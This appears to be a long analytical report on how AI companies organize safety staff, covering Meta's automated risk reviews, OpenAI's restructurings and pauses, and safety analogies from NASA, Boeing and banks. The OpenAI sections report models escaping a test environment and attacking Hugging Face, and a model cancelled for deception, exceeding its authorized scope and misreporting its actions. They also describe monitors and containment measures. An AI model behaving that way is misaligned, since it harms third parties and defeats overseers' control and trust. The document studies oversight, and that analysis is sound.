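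Some of these moves also have an innocent explanation. Companies regularly shift all their AI staff, not only safety specialists, between central groups and product groups. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a commentary on Meta's 2022 reorganization, noted that Microsoft and Google had made similar changes, and that in 2019 only 37% of large AI companies had a central AI group. If a company moves its AI engineers into product teams, it may move the people who check their work simply to keep the two together. But the new managers may not have a use for an ethicist, as they always will for engineers.

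### Automating Meta's risk reviews

In 2025 Meta went further with a different group of staff, those who reviewed the risks of new features before release. Allyn and Bond (2025) describe for NPR how the company justified automating up to 90% of these reviews. In March Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, wrote to staff that the company was "empowering product teams". An automated system would set the requirements for a change, and the product team itself would confirm that it had met them. The rollout sped up in April and May.

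Embedding a safety specialist puts someone who understands the danger among a product team's engineers. Meta's change uses the language of embedding, but it gave product teams more of the decision and left the specialists outside to handle exceptions. According to Allyn and Bond, Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so the change also gave more of the decision to people with an interest in approving launches.

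The best argument for automation is the workload. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI because human reviewers can only do so much. She added that people would have to check the systems. Ruth's central team of ten, for example, had 450 working weeks a year for 480 changes, less than a week for each. If software could safely clear 90% of the changes, the team would have more than nine weeks for each of the remaining 48. That could be a much better use of specialists than having them skim everything.

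The extra time for each change depends on the company keeping all ten people on the team. If the company cut the team to one person, she would have 45 weeks for 48 changes, and each would get as little time as before. In October 2025, about five months after the NPR report, Meta laid off more than 100 people in privacy and risk, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, which cites Business Insider. Protti told staff that better technology meant "we don't need as many roles". Without knowing the size of the risk organization, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the remaining reviewers have more or less time for each difficult case.

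The calculation also assumes that the software sorts the changes correctly. The product group fills in the questionnaire, and the engineers who built the homework chatbot's memory feature might honestly describe it as a small improvement to storage. Their answers might contain no sign that the safeguards weaken after twenty days. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it relied on human expertise for "novel or complex issues", but someone must first recognise that an issue is novel.

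Meta kept more of the old arrangement where it faced legal constraints. Its European headquarters in Ireland was to keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, which regulates large platforms more strictly. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to conduct privacy reviews since 2012, according to current and former employees. That agreement evidently did not stop Meta from automating them.

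Automation at Meta has had mixed results since then. Stan's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) reports that the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving the work to AI, but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. The May layoffs affected the integrity team, which handles harmful content, according to SightsIn Plus' *Meta Lays Off 8,000 Employees, Shifts Focus to AI, 10% Workforce Affected* (2026), a short trade article that does not name its sources. In November 2026, employees who work on content moderation told the Guardian that some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that one employee tried repeatedly to reach certain teams about a problem before learning that Meta had disbanded them.

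This evidence is only indirect, because moderators judge posts that people have already published, whereas risk reviewers have to imagine what a new feature might do. Meta also disputes it, saying that in its latest tests the new AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. An average like that can hide the failure the employees described, which was worst in languages other than English. If 90% of mistakes used to be in English, and those fell by 20% while mistakes in other languages rose by half, the total would still fall by 13%. This example is hypothetical, and Meta may have improved in every language. Automated reviewers may also do some things that people cannot. A good one could run hundreds of twenty-day conversations with a chatbot overnight, which would have saved Ruth a week.

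### Whether product engineers take up the work

Defenders of embedding can object that counting specialists leaves out the safety work everyone else does. If the company that went from 24 full-time equivalents to nine has 1,500 engineers, it could make up the lost fifteen by having each engineer spend 1% of their time on safety, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week.

This arrangement is less useful than its total hours suggest because the minutes mostly don't add up to longer projects. Over a 45-week year, each engineer would have 18 hours for safety, so even one who saved them all would need more than two years to match the week Ruth spent on her test. Twenty-four minutes is enough to run a standard set of prompts and read the results. For anything longer, the company would have to pool the time and give it to a few people, which would make them safety specialists again.

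The cases offer patchy evidence that engineers take up the work. At Microsoft, the main evidence is the company's own statement about growing numbers in product teams. The ethics and society team had also published its toolkit, including the Judgment Call game, so designers could keep using it without the team. They may not have, since the former employee complained that people could not see how the principles applied to them until someone showed them.

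Facebook's ranking changes are better evidence, because they lasted for at least ten months after the merger. But a finished repair can stay in the code without anyone protecting it, so their survival doesn't show much about whether engineers looked for new problems, which was the work that needed specialists. Google's move is barely relevant, because most of the reviewers moved together to another review team, leaving less for engineers to take over.

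Of the companies in these cases, only Meta clearly handed product teams part of a review job. The work therefore continued, and it may even reach small changes that no reviewer used to look at. Meta could measure how well the teams do it. It says it audits the automated decisions, so it presumably knows how often a human reviewer would have stopped a change that the system let through. Neither NPR nor Fortune got that figure from the company.

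## Whether an integrated safety group can still stop a launch: OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can see more clearly at OpenAI than at the companies described so far what relocated safety specialists can do when they object to a launch. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission. In July 2026 it put its safety staff under a research executive, arguing that this would involve them earlier in launch decisions. Within three months it had paused some of its training and cancelled a model it had planned to release.

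### Three teams dissolved in two years

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts. The company told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research, which was already a version of the embedding argument. Leike, however, publicly complained that safety had come second to products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

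People outside that team were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and that only about 16 remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". These figures are one former employee's estimate. They also seem to count only the original group, so they may leave out anyone OpenAI hired or moved into the work in the meantime.

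OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. It ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said that the economic researchers would move to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify where the others would go. A colleague who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards and told staff that the team's closure was part of the reason.

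OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, while Gizmodo writes only that it "seems to have been". It probably wasn't a successor in the sense of doing the same work. Superalignment had been gone for about four months when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, created the post of head of mission alignment. He described the job as working across the company to get all its pieces, including its culture, right for the mission, which sounds more like advising the company than researching how to control AI. OpenAI called the disbanding a routine reorganization and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. The Next Web included Mission Alignment in its list of disbanded safety teams in July 2026 but left it out of a similar list in August.

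OpenAI did replace some safety leaders. Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024 when Lilian Weng left, and Saachi Jain took over from him in 2026. His work included testing new models for dangerous abilities, which OpenAI has to do for every major release. OpenAI filled that job again each time its holder left, but Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which dealt with more distant problems, ended when their leaders left. This fits the worry that a company under pressure to release products will give up its long-term safety research first.

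### The merger of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganization that merged safety with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already head of alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend), became vice-president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to her.

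Chen's public reason, given in a statement, was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In the memo, he gave a different reason. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals, he wrote, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

The coordination argument is reasonable. Suppose testing takes two weeks after the researchers hand over a finished model. That is a sixth of a twelve-week release cycle but half of a four-week one, and at the faster pace somebody will soon look for a way to shorten it. Testers who work in the research organization can start during training. But a company can also make coordination easier by releasing models less often, and in the memo, as Zeff quotes it, Chen treated the faster pace as a given.

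The arrangement at OpenAI also differs from the one Meta described in 2023. OpenAI's safety staff kept their own head, who answers to a research executive, instead of joining the groups that build and sell ChatGPT. They should therefore feel less direct pressure from a launch date than an embedded specialist like Ruth would.

The arrangement has its own conflict of interest, though. Glaese is responsible for making OpenAI's models behave well, and Jain's staff test whether they do, so a bad result reflects badly on the work of Jain's own boss. The critics described by The Next Web objected more generally that safety staff who answer to a research executive are less independent than a team with its own reporting line, and will find it harder to hold up a release.

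Gizmodo offered the generous explanation that the industry is immature and the points where a company needs safety checks may keep moving. It also noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster. That was fair in July, but the events of the next three months provided some evidence, most of it in OpenAI's favor.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

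The Preparedness team was the group most closely concerned with catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2025) described the team's focus as "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" the abilities of its most advanced models and the disasters they might cause. When the company advertised for a new head of preparedness, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job would sit within Safety Systems and involve running tests, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026. He still held it at the time of the July merger, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

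In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays the report and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

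The two accounts agree, despite the denial, that different people are in charge of different risks. OpenAI also did not dispute that Scandinaro had moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves, a narrower subject than the one it hired him for about five months earlier. The accounts disagree on whether the people who now lead on each risk still make up a team. If a team needs its own manager, budget and goals, the answer depends on facts that OpenAI has not published, such as whether anyone below Jain sets priorities across all the risks. If nobody does, the team has lost its dedicated head, and Jain has taken on that job in addition to her others.

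It also matters whom the specialists report to. The Next Web originally reported that the decision rested with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". OpenAI replied that the specialists' reporting line leads to the head of safety. Both can be true, since a cybersecurity specialist can sit among the engineers and still report to Jain. But if OpenAI's reply is accurate, no product manager sets these specialists' pay, and the change damages their independence less than the first reports implied.

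The more serious loss may be an overview of risks across subjects. A model is most dangerous when it is good at breaking into computers and also inclined to do things nobody asked for. A cybersecurity specialist would measure the ability and an alignment researcher the inclination, but somebody has to combine their findings, and a head of preparedness was the obvious person. The company may find that several people each understand part of the risk, much as OpenAI said that ethics had no single owner.

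### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI has a written procedure for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, which ought to make its decisions depend less on who reports to whom. The company first published the framework in December 2023. In the current version, which OpenAI explained in April 2025, the process starts with two documents. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work.

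The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, reviews both, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it must have them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

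No safety specialist has launch authority under this procedure. The advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI confirmed in a separate statement on safety that company leadership makes the final decisions. The safety staff therefore had no formal veto to lose in the July merger. The merger could still change a lot, because it affected the people who run the tests and their chain of managers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the specialists have some real authority as long as their reports are honest and somebody reads them.

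The board committee looks more like an independent check. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general later secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if a model passed the company's own thresholds. Its members don't work for Glaese or Chen, but they are part-time directors, and much of what they know about a model presumably comes from the company's staff. If they learn of a problem from Jain's reports, they depend on her access, just as a vice president would.

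The law requires some of OpenAI's safety practices. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its own approach, including where that approach went further than the law required. The company can rewrite the commitments that go beyond the law, and in August it announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework.

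### The August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the halted tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On 7 August, within weeks of the first alarm, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

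On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger step. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

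The pause was real but narrow. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and restarted the large one on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold but judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, 27 days after the first public warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections. Outsiders cannot measure how much the pause delayed the release, because the release date was unclear even before the pause, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had noted.

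OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that the new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI had once promised Leike's Superalignment team the same percentage, though of a different total, and the team still struggled to get computing power. Nobody has to request a budget every quarter for a monitor that must run before training can continue, which is a good argument for building safety into research systems.

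OpenAI also gave some of its staff a limited power to stop work. When the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in most launch disputes it falls on the person who objects. The rule is the clearest case in the public record of integrated safety staff having authority to stop something, although it covers training and testing, not launches.

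That may matter more than it seems, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Even a head of safety with an absolute veto over releases could not have used it to stop them. When a company's models can do harm before release, the people who monitor training need the power to stop it, and they have to work closely with the researchers. This is probably the best reason for OpenAI's merger, stronger than the one about coordination.

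Safety staff can't take all the credit for the pause, because a rule was already in place. The Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards during development of a Critical model, which Fortune's report describes as a commitment to pause. Specialists had to recognize that Astra might be that dangerous, which they did within days of the evaluations. After that, the leaders could not have carried on as before without breaking a published promise.

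OpenAI's explanations of the pause also differ a little. It told reporters on 18 August that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that, after the incident, it had paused certain training for two weeks to harden its systems. These statements may be compatible, since the incident could have added urgency to existing plans, but they make it hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done without it. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for similar advances outside OpenAI.

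### The cancelled model

The September decision is better evidence, because it stopped a launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the new model, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day. Jain told the press that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

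*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorized and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at working through tasks without human help. A model that works alone for hours is worth more to customers, but it also has the greatest need to stay within its instructions and tell the truth about what it did. The misbehaviour therefore affected the model's main selling point, and OpenAI could not easily release it with that feature switched off.

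This is a good sign for the integrated arrangement. The problem came to light before launch, and the company acted on it. The decision came less than three months after the merger, when a weakened safety group would have found it hard to win an argument. The tests also measured alignment, the subject that Glaese leads. Even if reporting to her made Jain's staff reluctant to deliver bad news about it, their result reached the people who could cancel the launch.

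A comparison with an earlier model also seems to favour the merger. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the same week Heidecke told staff he was leaving, so the company had almost certainly approved the launch under the old reporting line. Zeff noted that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-5.6 showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. In September, with safety now part of research, the company refused to release another model whose behaviour had got worse.

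But the reporting line was not the only thing that had changed by September. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, adding decoy systems that a model could attack. One version of GPT-5.6, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the runs that simulated the original conditions. GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so its successor had to meet a much higher standard than GPT-5.6 had. GPT-6.1 Astra could have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6. If so, OpenAI had raised its standard, which it could also have done with a separate safety team.

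OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it might have. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 25 days, and the company had released two other new models the week before. Customers still had an excellent OpenAI product. Stopping a launch would be harder if Jain's tests gave the same result when OpenAI had nothing new to sell and a competitor had just taken the lead.

### Who stopped it, and why

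In August, The Next Web suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. The September result was mixed. The New York Times broke the story, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), but OpenAI confirmed it within hours and had its head of safety explain the reasons.

Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it. OpenAI's posts about August describe what "we" concluded and what "we" paused. The Next Web pointed out that the company had not identified who made the August decision, and the September reports don't identify the decision-maker either. Who made the decision affects how much the cancelled launch shows about embedding.

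Jain's staff may have run the tests, recommended cancelling the launch, and persuaded leaders who were inclined to go ahead. If so, integrated specialists used real authority, which would be strong evidence that the arrangement works. The board's committee may have insisted, in which case a check from outside the management chain stopped the launch. Or Altman and the other executives may have decided that a deceptive model was too embarrassing to release that autumn, whatever the safety staff advised. In all three cases someone had to run the tests honestly and report a bad result, so the episode is fairly good evidence that integrated staff had access, but weaker evidence that they had authority.

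Executives had their own reasons to be cautious, because OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing and a second security scandal in three months could have cost it a great deal. But the listing also gave them a strong reason to release the company's most capable model, which could help show investors fast growth. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Greg Brockman, the co-founder running the product teams, hoped to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Brockman presented the departure of senior executives that summer as a change in corporate focus, and Altman had told staff to drop what he called side quests. The listing therefore does not explain the cancellation by itself.

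Legal pressure probably mattered less to this decision. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, but their subpoena concerned advertising, user data and internal policies, though a model that lied to users could have given them something new to investigate. The federal government was more directly involved. OpenAI had told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra, and had released GPT-5.6 only after the government approved it. The company would have had to explain a worse model to officials who were already paying attention.

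Other companies were also slowing down, or at least said they were. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the leading developers had all adopted the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. This slightly lowered the commercial risk of a delay. OpenAI still went further than its main rival, Anthropic, which had withdrawn its earlier commitment to pause training in February and maintained in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

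A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much these pressures weaken the evidence. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's leaders follow good safety advice on its merits or only when a scandal would be very damaging. Leaders of the first kind would cancel a model like GPT-6.1 Astra 80% of the time in any year. Leaders of the second kind would cancel it 60% of the time in September 2026, with so many people watching, but only 10% of the time in a quiet year. After the September cancellation, the observer should raise the chance that the leaders follow advice on its merits from 50% to 57%. The same cancellation in a quiet year would have raised it to 89%.

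The outside pressures made it easy for OpenAI to listen to its safety staff in September 2026, but they don't show that the staff were powerless.

The public evidence is also selective, because outsiders hear about cancelled launches when a newspaper finds out or a product fails to appear, but rarely hear about launches that went ahead after a specialist objected. OpenAI released several models in September alone, and the public cannot tell whether Jain's staff objected to any of them.

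### What the critics can still argue

Leike's criticism is the oldest and the most sweeping. In 2024 he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web reports that he told the Financial Times in August 2026 that the company was ignoring safety in favour of building such products. He had run one of OpenAI's main safety teams, so he had seen how the company divided its resources. By 2026, though, he had spent two years at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

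Leike made the August remark before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that cancels a product for lying too much is not ignoring safety. But the cancellation is consistent with a more modest version of his view, that OpenAI puts products first in most ordinary decisions, such as how much computing power a long research project gets, and still stops when a model fails a test badly enough. The cancellation also does not address his original complaint, which was about resources.

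The departures partly support that version. Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar all left in the summer of 2026, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization just as those models were found to be breaking out of their test environments. Another of Axios's sources described the executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of poor performers. But the people who left knew whom to call when something went wrong. Jain had led safety teams under the old structure, which probably helped. If she leaves too, the integrated group will have no senior staff who remember that structure.

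Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also connected the planned changes to the Preparedness Framework with Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. There are good reasons to change the framework, since it starts from what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Capability and behavior overlap, though, because OpenAI treats a model's own unauthorized actions as one way a Critical model could cause severe cyber harm, so the existing framework may already have counted against the launch. Clearer rules about deception would leave less to the leaders' discretion. However, the same leaders will approve the new text, and the August pause shows how useful it was that they had committed themselves beforehand.

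### OpenAI's position in November 2026

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. The ideal is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

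A required safety case would help safety specialists a good deal. Under most review systems, a launch goes ahead unless someone objects. If the researchers must first write down why the next run is safe, a specialist only has to find a flaw in the argument, not prove that harm will follow. This works only if somebody can reject a bad argument. When the author and the judge of a safety case both report to Glaese, she will sometimes have to choose between her research schedule and her safety staff.

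OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's protections into three stages. During research, it contains models in closed environments. Before and during use inside the company, it tests their alignment and monitors what they do. After release, it guards against both misuse by customers and bad behaviour by the models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary, adds that models are trained without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that one has got online. For research tasks, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

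Most of these protections act well before a launch, and only people who work closely with the researchers could run them. They make the integrated arrangement look more sensible than it did in July. OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, as an outsider would hope, though a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came out in November.

The 35 seconds measure how fast the system obeys an instruction. Deciding who may give that instruction when a manager would rather wait is harder. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly settles this for training. For launches, the company's leadership still decides, and it can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which advises it. Without revealing anything about any model, OpenAI could show how much the group's advice counts by publishing how many times each year its leaders rejected a recommendation to delay or restrict a release. Learning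 that leaders had accepted five of six recommended delays, for example, would do more to settle the argument about integration than another cancelled launch.

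## Arrangements that combine embedded staff with an independent check

OpenAI moved its safety specialists closer to its researchers and left the final decision on each release with its executives. A company can put safety specialists inside the teams that build things and still give somebody outside those teams the power to veto their decisions. NASA, Boeing, large banks and big software companies have all tried some version of this, and official investigators have examined how well it worked after accidents.

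### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Two weeks later the shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

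NASA's safety staff were present in the team that assessed the foam strike, in the engineering room that supported the flight, and in the management team that ran it. The investigators found that they were "largely silent" in all three, and blamed this partly on funding. NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for most of their money, and each programme "bought" as much safety work as it could afford. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA went further and assigned its safety staff to the directorate that prepared the shuttles for flight, which is close to what AI companies mean by embedding. The investigators thought this made the staff more dependent on the programme and likely to become too familiar with the work they were checking.

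After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission had already recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office, but it mostly set policy and gave advice, while safety staff almost everywhere else still relied on the programmes for money. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not change the arrangement, which lasted 17 years. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles at once, for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch.

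The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was a technical authority, a group of engineers who would own the safety requirements. At the time, the shuttle programme could exempt itself from its own rules by granting a waiver, a formal permission to fly with a known hazard. NASA's list of critical items had 4,222 entries in the most dangerous category, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The board wanted the new authority to be the only body that could grant waivers, to decide what counted as an anomaly, and to verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick.

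A central hub can own a requirement, which is different from having a right to object. If Ruth's company worked this way, the hub would set a standard for how a chatbot must behave in long conversations, and Ruth would use her access to the product to run the test. If the chatbot failed, her product manager would have to ask the hub for a waiver, because the hub would have authority over the standard. Ruth would not have to win an argument with him, only report the result honestly.

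The investigators took the idea partly from the US Navy. Managers of submarine programmes cannot change a safety requirement without approval from the organization that owns it, and a separate group verifies compliance. By then the Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies Air Force launches. The rockets it verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Verification probably explains only part of the difference, since the Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets and spent more on each launch.

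The same findings give some support to embedding. The investigators thought the shuttle programme had effective safety practices on the shop floor, where workers checked their own routine tasks. They also criticized NASA for keeping its system safety engineers, who look for dangers in the design as a whole, separate from mainstream engineering and so too weak to influence the design.

### NASA after the reform

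NASA set up a technical authority and an Engineering and Safety Center, which tests and analyses high-risk projects. The Center's funding and reporting are independent of the agency's programmes, according to NASA (2023). The hardest recent test of these changes came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule could not be fully controlled for a time as it carried two astronauts towards the International Space Station.

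NASA published its investigation in February 2026. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish for two companies that could fly astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. "Programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds," he wrote, as quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Investigators had reached a similar conclusion in 2003.

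Isaacman also blamed a lack of access. NASA had bought Starliner as a service and supervised its development lightly, so it did not know the system well enough to certify it confidently. Even an engineer who is paid independently has to rely on what the builder says about a spacecraft she has never worked on.

But after weeks of ground tests, NASA returned Starliner empty, and its astronauts came home in a SpaceX craft in March 2025. In 2003, by contrast, shuttle managers refused to request pictures of Columbia's wing. The comparison suggests that something had improved, though NASA did not credit any particular office when it announced the findings, and memories of Columbia may have mattered as much as how the agency was organized.

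A technical authority also needs constant upkeep. According to NASA, the panel that advises the agency and Congress on safety listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in its 2025 report. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that the panel wants the authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, with consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders, and that the panel worries about staff losses and uncertain budgets.

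### Boeing's engineers after the 737 MAX

Boeing changed its engineers' reporting lines but kept most of them in their existing teams. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Most Boeing engineers had reported first to the managers of their aircraft programmes, who were also responsible for cost and schedule. In September 2019 Boeing announced that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer instead. It also created a central safety organization and a board safety committee.

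Engineers kept working on the same aircraft, so they lost little access. Their pay and promotion now depended on someone whose main job was engineering. This is roughly the arrangement that is best under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which specialists work close to the product but their rewards are separate from the launch.

Some Boeing employees check the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) while Boeing pays them. In 2020, the U.S. House transportation committee reported on a survey Boeing had conducted of these employees in 2016, when the company was getting the 737 MAX certified. Of those who answered, 39% had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The FAA could still ground the aircraft, and did so for 20 months, but only after the second crash.

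An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024, more than four years after the crashes, that Boeing's new management of these employees left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. The panel also found that retaliation was still possible through decisions about pay and furloughs, so Boeing had not fully separated these employees from the people who could punish them.

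A month before that report, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a mistake on the factory floor, and the engineers' reporting lines probably had little to do with it. But Gomez and colleagues use Boeing to illustrate a more general problem. The company had documented its procedures, and only audits of what staff did revealed that they had not followed them.

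### Banks and their limits on risk

Large banks have the most formal version of the mixed arrangement, the three lines of defense model, which Schuett proposed for AI companies. Traders and lenders are the first line, often with risk staff beside them. The second line is a separate risk department that limits how much risk they can take. These limits give the department power, because a trader who reaches one should have to stop or ask permission.

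In 2012 one unit of JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on complicated credit bets. A Senate investigation found that the unit had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and had adopted a new way of calculating its risk that roughly halved the reported figure. The bank's own review found that the unit had too few risk staff, and that its risk committee seldom met and had no regular members from outside the unit. JPMorgan had all three lines of defense, but in this unit the people meant to challenge the traders worked mainly as part of their team.

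A British parliamentary commission reached a similar conclusion about the industry in 2013. It thought the lines had become blurred and that staff who earned revenue had far more status than those who checked them. A bank can also leave the separate function without a leader. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed the following March.

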